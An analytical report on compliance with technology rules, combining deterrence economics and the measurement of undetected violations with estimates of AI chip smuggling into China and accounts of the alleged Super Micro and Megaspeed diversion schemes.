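# Compliance with technology rules when breaking them pays: the evidence from firms and states

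## What does it mean to obey a technology rule, and how is hidden cheating measured?

Governments and international bodies restrict many valuable technologies. The United States uses export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad, to keep advanced computing chips from China. Treaties forbid most states to build nuclear weapons, European law limits what companies may do with personal data, and sports federations ban drugs that make athletes faster. In each case somebody can benefit from breaking the rule, and the benefit is often greater when a competitor is already breaking it. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied for decades how often people, firms and states obey such rules, and why. Their evidence is incomplete because successful violations leave no official record. Any compliance rate is therefore an estimate, and readers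 need to know how it was calculated as much as they need the number itself.

Compliance is behaviour that meets a rule's requirements, even when the reason for it has nothing to do with the rule. For example, when the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell along with their output, so they complied perfectly with many environmental treaties by accident (Raustiala 2000, *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*).

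Avoidance means keeping within the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The postwar trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese steel, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers limited their own sales and the US government imposed no official quota. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes this case and leaves open whether the arrangement broke the treaty.

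The history of whaling illustrates both evasion, which means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, and effectiveness, which is how far a rule changes the outcome its makers cared about. An international commission set yearly catch quotas. According to Chayes and Chayes, the member states complied fully, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Raustiala adds that the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. On this account, the rule had near-perfect compliance and hardly any effect. By 2000, however, evidence had emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have gone far over its quota. A popular example of full compliance with an ineffective rule was therefore also partly a case of evasion, which no one could have detected from the official returns alone.

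Many breaches involve no intent to cheat. *Tax gaps*, a statistical report by the British tax authority, HMRC, divides the difference between tax owed and tax paid among eight kinds of behaviour. These include error, carelessness and disagreement over what the law means, as well as evasion and avoidance.

### When a violation pays

The standard account of deliberate violation comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the punishment expressed in money, and p for the probability that the offender suffers it. With probability p the offender ends up with Y − f, and with probability 1 − p keeps the whole of Y. The average outcome is

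p(Y − f) + (1 − p)Y = Y − pf.

For anyone who cares only about the average, a violation pays when Y is larger than pf. The product pf is the expected penalty.

Suppose a company can earn $10 million more from a forbidden sale than from its best lawful one, and the fine is $30 million, three times the gain. If the company has a one-in-five chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty is only $6 million, so the sale is still worth making. The enforcer can make the sale unprofitable on average by raising the chance of punishment above one in three, or by raising the fine above $50 million.

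In this simple version, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker noted that judges generally thought certainty deterred more than severity, and he showed that this holds in his model only if offenders enjoy risk. Offenders who dislike risk are deterred more by severity. Fines also have a limit that the formula leaves out, because a trading company cannot lose more than it owns. A fine above that amount adds no deterrence.

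Becker agreed that an enforcer could cut offences almost at will by setting p, the chance of punishment, near one and f, the penalty, above the gain. But police, courts and prisons cost money, and at some point preventing another offence costs more than the harm it would have done, so on his account a sensible enforcer tolerates some violations.

The offender in Becker's model acts alone, but a firm or a state usually has a rival. The table gives invented yearly profits, in millions of dollars before any penalty, for two competing firms that could each break a rule. Firm A's profit comes first in each cell.

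| | Firm B obeys | Firm B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A obeys | 50, 50 | 25, 60 |
| Firm A breaks the rule | 60, 25 | 45, 45 |

If B obeys, A gains 10 by cheating (60 instead of 50). If B cheats, A gains 20 by cheating too (45 instead of 25), because cheating also spares A the loss from falling behind. This whole gain, including the avoided loss, is the competitive incentive. Both firms would rather both obey than both cheat, but without penalties each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoners' dilemma. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, its repeated form has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s, and in that work an institution's main job is to supply information about who is complying.

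Adding an expected penalty to the table shows why such information is useful. Both firms still cheat if the penalty is 6, and both obey if it is above 20. Between 10 and 20, the outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other. At 15, a firm does best by obeying if it expects its rival to obey, and by cheating if it expects its rival to cheat. Verification, in which someone other than the regulated party checks that a rule is being kept, can therefore sustain a bargain even where it adds nothing to the punishment. It can also end one if the checker finds that the rival has been cheating.

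The table fits best where the forbidden thing gives its owner a lead over a competitor, as a better weapon or a faster computer does. It fits less well where the profit comes from a high black-market price, because each additional smuggler pushes the price down and leaves less profit for the next.

### Counting violations that nobody has caught

Becker defined p as convictions divided by all offences. The courts publish the first number. Nobody has the second.

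The detection rate is the share of all violations that the enforcer, or anyone else, discovers. If investigators know of K violations and the detection rate is d, the true total is K ÷ d. If 40 violations are known, a detection rate of 80% means there were 50 in total, while a rate of 10% means there were 400. If 1,000 firms were subject to the rule and each offender broke it once, the compliance rate was 95% in the first case and 60% in the second.

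A wrong guess about d also makes the estimate of deterrence wrong. An enforcer cannot punish violations that nobody has discovered, so a detection rate of 10% means that p is at most 10%, and the expected value of the $30 million fine in the earlier example is at most $3 million. A small number of known cases can therefore mean either that deterrence works or that it barely exists. Similarly, a jump in cases may come from more cheating or from better policing. The accounting firm KPMG, reporting on the 2026 edition of the British tax figures, notes that the tax authority has become better at finding and recording non-compliance since 2019–20, so estimates from before and after may not be comparable.

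Researchers can estimate the detection rate, d, by comparing the known violations with a second, independent list. Suppose a smuggler's stolen ledger lists 30 forbidden shipments, and the police already knew of 6 of them. That suggests a detection rate of about 20%, so if the police know of 40 cases in all, the true total is roughly 200. The method assumes that shipments in the ledger were neither easier nor harder to catch than the rest. If both lists overrepresent large and careless smugglers, the overlap is too big and the estimated total too small.

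Besides the regulated parties' own reports, investigators have five main kinds of evidence about hidden cheating, and each is biased in its own way.

- Official cases, such as fines and convictions, give the firmest proof of any single violation. They undercount the total, and they lean towards offenders whom the authorities chose to investigate and could prove guilty. Careful cheats are missing.
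- Random tests remove the investigator's choice, since everyone has the same chance of selection. HMRC lists its random enquiries, with surveys and administrative records, among the main sources for its estimates. A random test still misses whatever the inspector cannot find, and it requires a right of access that no outsider has over a sovereign state without consent.
- Anonymous surveys can reach violations that no inspector saw. People who fear exposure deny what they did, which pulls the figure down. Randomised response surveys, which use chance to hide what any one person has admitted, reduce the fear, though careless answers can then push the figure up.
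- Physical and market traces include gases in the air, exhaust measured on the road and the street price of a forbidden product. Cheats find these hard to suppress. But a trace rarely identifies the violator, and to turn it into a number of violations an analyst must first estimate what it would look like if everybody obeyed. The error can go either way.
- Leaks and whistleblowers show from the inside how a scheme worked. They come from wherever somebody happened to have a grievance or a conscience, so they say little about how common the scheme is.

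Tax authorities regularly have to estimate how much cheating they fail to detect. According to *Ensuring complete gap estimates*, updated in October 2026, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) applies "non-detection factors" to estimates built on its compliance data, to account for what its own officers missed. These factors are judgements, but the ATO publishes them, so anyone who disagrees can substitute their own.

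Even a good estimate of non-compliance depends on what is counted. HMRC (2026) put the British tax gap for 2024–25 at 6.4% of the tax due. KPMG reports from the same statistics that 55% of small businesses under-declared their corporation tax in 2022–23. The figures cover different taxes and years, but they also differ because the first measures the share of tax that is missing and the second measures the share of taxpayers who under-declared. Compliance with the same rule can be high by the first measure and low by the second. For a technology where one violation does most of the harm, a good result on either measure offers little reassurance.

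### What a high compliance rate proves

International lawyers have long believed that if compliance could be counted, the rate would be high. The legal scholar Louis Henkin made the often-repeated remark that almost all nations observe almost all their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes shared this outlook but doubted that anyone could ever test it. They asked how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and gave three reasons for it. Officials have too little time to keep reassessing every treaty, so bureaucracies follow the standing rule. States sign only what they consent to. And governments feel some obligation to keep their word, or they would hardly spend years negotiating the text.

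Chayes and Chayes argue that wilful cheating is rare, and that most failures come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that large changes take. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases was signed, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report how much of those gases they used. Most of those that failed to report were developing countries that could not gather the data without help. The remedy is therefore to manage compliance through clearer rules, technical and financial aid, more openness and patient settlement of disputes. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to American speed limits, which drivers exceed by perhaps ten miles an hour on average without causing much alarm. They judge compliance by whether deviation stays within acceptable bounds.

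Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance rates were high but rejected the lesson drawn from them. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and at fifteen in a rival district that made no such cuts, and finds similarly few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras in her own district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they tend to choose ones they can comply with.

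The board member should have measured difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100% if left alone. A threat of retaliation lasting two periods is enough to hold them to a 5% reduction. Deeper cuts tempt each side more and need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Compliance with the 5% treaty would look excellent with hardly any visible enforcement, but a negotiator could not infer from it how a 30% treaty would fare.

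Downs and colleagues' evidence from real treaties points the same way, though they chose the cases. GATT authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper trade liberalisation in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member votes to reject them. Under eleven weakly enforced fisheries commissions, rich states that could have monitored their fleets saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits. This is the situation in the right-hand column of the payoff table, and poor drafting and poverty do not explain it. Downs and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the management view, without claiming that they are typical. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement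 combined. Their cases cannot show which features of enforcement work best.

They are surely right on the narrower point. If 98% of equally sized firms obey a rule to cut emissions by 2%, and the rest do nothing, emissions fall by just under 2%. If only 60% obey a rule to halve emissions, the total falls by 30%. The second rule cuts emissions about fifteen times as much, despite having far more violators. Raustiala concluded that high compliance may be a sign of low effectiveness, and urged scholars to study the effects of rules. Some then stopped measuring compliance, which Putnam (2019) calls an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour.

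Compliance rates can also mislead if the states that join a treaty were already likely to comply. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined an optional commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted such payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. But the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF had been urging countries to sign once they had lifted their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little effect beyond the conditions that led states to make it.

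Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed with von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and von Stein's method cut this to 13. Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for self-selection, and found that the correction accounted for only about 3.5 points of that 14-point drop. Other modelling choices, such as how to treat the passage of time, produced most of the rest. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that a government that improves its behaviour to sign is already responding to the treaty, and that a treaty can attract governments that are willing to comply and still constrain them when they are later tempted to break it. This seems a fair objection to von Stein's strongest claim, but the raw gap of 50 points still cannot be used to judge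 what the commitment achieved.

Self-selection is a smaller problem with national law because a company usually cannot opt out, though it can lobby over the text or move its business elsewhere. The problem is worst with voluntary pledges, where a company decides whether to sign and often writes the terms.

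## How many restricted AI chips have reached China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, in breach of US export controls. That is the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch, a research institute that tracks computing power, puts a 90% chance on the true figure lying between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the trade investigators have missed.

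The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip. Analysts convert counts of other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak arithmetic speed, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. This measure leaves out memory, so it undervalues chips that are slow at arithmetic but good at running trained AI models.

### Which chips the rules covered

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of their links to other chips. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, this stopped sales of Nvidia's A100. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement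 to the H20, an even weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

The US then loosened its policy. It let H20 sales resume in July 2025, though China restricted imports of them, and in December it opened the way for the much stronger H200. BIS has since approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

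Few US-licensed H200s have reached mainland China, because Beijing admits them case by case. James reports that most of each Chinese buyer's US-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November 2026 (*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Crawford (*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, 2026). US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so on a strict reading those chips have already reached China, but they were licensed rather than smuggled.

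On 19 November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again with an interim final rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two main additions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one for chips going to any data centre, in any country, that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

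### From known cases to a total

Epoch made two separate estimates and blended them. The first starts with diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips on to a forbidden one. Epoch listed twelve cases from indictments and news reports of 2024 and 2025, the smallest involving six chips attributed to a college student. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the H100-equivalents: servers that employees of the manufacturer Super Micro allegedly sold through a front company (141,000), and chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000).

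Most of these allegations remain unproved, so Epoch discounts them. The Super Micro indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers. It says that most of them went to China, but explicitly identifies only $510 million worth that did. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of them. For Megaspeed, it allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It then assumes that the reports as a whole are about 80% accurate.

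Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a technical note. No one has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch drew on research on other offences, which suggests that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch argues that smuggled chips are easier to discover than most contraband, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments.

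A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on this one assumption. It uses the midpoint of each discount, which gives 106,000 chips from Super Micro (three quarters of its total), 55,500 from Megaspeed (half of its total) and all of the remaining 30,000 or so. These add up to about 191,000, and 80% of that is 153,000. Dividing 153,000 by the detection rate gives the estimated total. The last column leaves out Megaspeed.

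| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Total without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,085,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 435,000 |
| 33% | 465,000 | 330,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 135,000 |

Epoch's own simulation repeatedly draws each input at random instead of fixing it at a midpoint. It gives a median of 530,000 for this half of the analysis, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds about 920,000 to the simplified total, while raising it to 80% removes only 420,000. Very high estimates of the hidden trade therefore depend mainly on very low detection rates.

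Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, but did not say how many it found there. The Megaspeed column matters because Epoch's estimate should come down if Nvidia's claim is right.

Dividing by a single rate also assumes that undiscovered schemes resemble the known ones. At a 25% detection rate, every case like Super Micro's implies three more of the same size that nobody has noticed. That is probably an exaggeration, because billion-dollar schemes are likely harder to hide than small ones. But very large schemes can stay hidden for a while. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, based on two people's accounts, that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange Chinese companies' shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is three times as many chips as in the largest case on Epoch's list, though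 some may be Megaspeed chips that Epoch had already counted.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch based its second estimate on the market inside China, where selling smuggled chips is not illegal, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold, mostly between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

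Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion side. The published median is 660,000, although any average of the two medians with that weighting would be below 615,000. The published figure is higher because both distributions have a long upper tail, and very large draws raise enough of the averages to increase the combined median. Part of the headline figure therefore comes from the averaging method, although 45,000 is small compared with the other uncertainties.

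Averaging also narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The estimates share some evidence, since five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch's list of resale cases, drawn from the same news stories. For the same reason, researchers can't estimate the detection rate from the overlap between the two lists, as they could if one list came from an independent source such as a smuggler's stolen ledger.

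### Other estimates

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 restricted AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk from server makers and send part of the order on to China. As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. In 2023, they had estimated only a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024.

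ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It added the CNAS figure for 2024, counting each chip as one H100, to its own simulated estimate of 312,000 for 2025. The same simulation had given 240,000 for 2025 before the Super Micro charges became public, so one indictment raised that year's estimate by 30%.

Epoch's estimate of total computing power is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but the two differ more over which chips were smuggled than over how many. Epoch counts 466,000 chips for the two years, while the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures add up to 378,000. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, which raises its estimate of computing power much more than its chip count.

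The broad agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

Other evidence is more independent but narrower. For its July 2026 report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often in large mixed orders and through resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. A state telecommunications institute, for example, bought four A100s. In a September follow-up, C4ADS (2026) traced another 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam,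 India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

The 56 chips C4ADS counted are about 0.01% of Epoch's total. C4ADS included only chips named in a document, over six months and for one type of buyer, so its figure is a minimum and cannot be scaled up. Not every contract proves smuggling, because China lawfully imported nearly 200,000 A100s before October 2022, by ChinaTalk's count, and some of those may have been resold since. The contracts do show that public institutions buy restricted hardware openly enough to leave written records.

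Customs data suggest a much larger flow. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, so the gap supports the estimates but doesn't prove them. It is still useful evidence because it doesn't rely on prosecutors or journalists.

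The evidence for 2026 is rougher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses data from SemiAnalysis, the authors' research firm, to estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so that would power roughly a million H100s. This is in the upper part of Epoch's range, but it may also include most of an additional year of smuggling.

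### A leak or a limit?

The smuggled chips' share of China's computing power depends on which other chips are counted. ChinaTalk estimates that China had lawfully imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents and made about 904,000 at home, and that Chinese companies could rent about a million more abroad. It assumes a world total of 20 million. The table uses these figures to calculate the smuggled chips' share under each smuggling estimate.

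| Smuggled total | Share of chips inside China | Share including rented chips abroad | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch, low) | 18% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 25% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 660,000 (Epoch, median) | 33% | 22% | 3.3% |
| 1,600,000 (Epoch, high) | 54% | 40% | 8% |

The first column supports the view that the control is failing. By Epoch's median estimate, a third of the computing power in China arrived illegally, and even by ChinaTalk's lower estimate, smugglers delivered about as much as lawful foreign sellers. The trade was also growing, with Epoch's median rising from 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 to 480,000 for 2025. Grunewald and Fist add that buyers in 2024 waited weeks rather than months and, by press accounts, paid little more than American customers.

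Nvidia prefers a measure like the one in the last column. The company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. By that measure, about 97% of the world's AI computing power was not smuggled. This figure is flawed as a compliance rate because most buyers of AI chips want to use them and were never tempted to resell them to China.

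A better argument that the control still binds is that China would have bought many more chips without it. Once H200 sales became possible, companies sought licences to sell China 3.4 million chips, about seven times the number that Epoch estimates smugglers moved in two years. US law doesn't account for the whole shortfall, because applicants may ask for more than they expect to sell and Beijing's own import limits now also reduce sales. Prices give the argument some support too. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which fits poorly with the press accounts of small markups. In one case $50 million of chips sold for $103 million, and in another $180 million sold for $230 million.

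The control has probably kept China's total well below what its companies wanted, but it has done much worse at denying China enough advanced chips for frontier work. Epoch's median estimate is comparable to everything xAI, a leading American AI developer, owned at the end of 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) equates over 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. But those chips are scattered among many buyers, and ChinaTalk questions how many of them work in large clusters, since Nvidia will not repair them.

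## Why did the checks on AI chips fail, and what has tighter enforcement changed?

The largest smuggling case on Epoch's list is also the best documented. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers made by the American company Super Micro to China without a licence. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

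According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the servers' final user. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 then sent servers on to China in unmarked boxes. The only figure they give for the diversion covers late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

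### How the company's checks failed

Super Micro's compliance staff responded to Company-1's growing orders by putting holds on shipments and starting audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Liaw was senior vice president for business development and a director, so if the charge is true, the compliance staff were trying to block sales that a far more senior colleague wanted.

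Checking documents did not help, because the people under suspicion supplied them. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

In August 2025 the company sent auditors to inspect the servers, and they recorded 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that Chang had arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that one auditor was away from the count, staying with a buyer. But even a diligent auditor could have been fooled, because counting boxes and serial numbers confirms only that objects with the right labels are in the warehouse. The export rule is about working chips, and nobody seems to have tested whether these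 worked.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it, and that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The Justice Department describes only an "attempt to pass" the inspection and does not claim that the inspectors were fooled, though some accounts treat this as a second successful deception.

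Both inspections also came late. The servers in the $510 million allegation had left by mid-May, about three months before the company's audit and seven months before the government's. An inspection after delivery can expose smugglers and help convict them, but it can't keep the chips out of China.

### What the courts have established

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. He must also give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, according to EconoTimes. His plea does not prove the case against anyone else or show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang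 remains at large.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces and expands the earlier charges. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, and brings in Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips account for much of the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes him as a fugitive.

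The charges against three tech executives appear to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The defendants are all individuals, and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. The charges make diversion through Megaspeed more plausible, but some of its alleged purchases may belong to the Super Micro case, so adding the totals from the two cases could count the same servers twice.

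In one of the new allegations, a compliance check correctly flagged a customer but was then bypassed. *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an Inquisitr news story written with AI tools, reports from the indictment that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If this is true, the hold blocked a named customer but not the person who would end up with the servers.

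Nvidia was also slow to screen out Megaspeed, which bought between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of its hardware from 2023 onwards, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Huang has since testified that diversion is hard to control because the leak probably lies with a "customer's customer's customer". That may be true of small resellers, but it is a weaker defence for Megaspeed, a multibillion-dollar buyer that Nvidia could cut off itself. Huang has also acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which makes it harder for outsiders to rely on Nvidia's judgement of this customer.

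### Checks that worked

Compliance controls worked better in other cases. In one, prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers for China through false customers in Thailand. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that they ordered 750 servers, worth $170 million, in October 2023. The order failed because of a seller's compliance controls, as did their attempt to order 500 more.

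*Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes three more prosecutions. The table lists them with the two cases above. Everything in its middle column is an allegation, except what Sun has admitted.

| Case | What prosecutors allege | What the checks did |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, with at least $510 million worth sent to China | Company holds did not last, and a company audit counted replicas |
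| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 750 and then 500 servers, with false buyers in Thailand | A seller's controls stopped the first order, and the second also failed |
| ALX Solutions | Chips sent to China through Singapore and Malaysia | The company failed a US government check in Singapore |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips sent to China by a property company with no property deals | Police and customs work stopped two other attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips |
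| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported under false labels | Investigators broke up the network after about two years |

The seller in the Zheng case acted before delivery, when a refusal could still stop the whole order. In Singapore, government officials with no sale to lose checked ALX. Super Micro's audit had neither advantage. These five prosecutions can't show how often each kind of check works, because prosecutors never see the smugglers who passed every inspection, and companies that turn away a suspicious buyer may not tell anyone.

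### What a smuggler gains and risks

According to Epoch, smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a large illegal transaction. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's BIS imposed a penalty of that size, fining Applied Materials $252 million for sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China.

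A reseller that buys $100 of chips and sells them for $200 gains $100. If the fine is $200, then by Becker's formula the chance of punishment has to be above 50% for the sale to lose money on average. The table applies the same calculation to other sellers and leaves out their costs, which would lower the figures.

| Seller | Gain on $100 of chips | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
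| Manufacturer at its usual price, with an invented 10% margin | $10 | 5% |
| Reseller who paid $180 million and received $230 million | $28 | 14% |
| Reseller with a 50% markup | $50 | 25% |
| Reseller with a 100% markup | $100 | 50% |

If officials based the fine on the resale price instead, the last two thresholds would fall to about 17% and 25%. Epoch's central estimate is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, and the chance of punishment must be lower. The maximum fine is therefore probably enough to deter a manufacturer that sells at its ordinary price, but not a reseller that can double its money.

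In practice the gap is wider. A large manufacturer has assets and a business to protect, but a shell company may have almost nothing by the time it is fined. A fine on the manufacturer also doesn't fall on the employee who arranged the sale. The real threat to people who arrange these sales is prison, and the main charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years. According to commentary on Mondaq, a legal website, BIS's criminal cases have usually ended in company settlements and outside monitoring, so the arrest of a senior executive is a change. But prison doesn't deter people the court can't reach, and two of the three defendants in the current indictment are fugitives.

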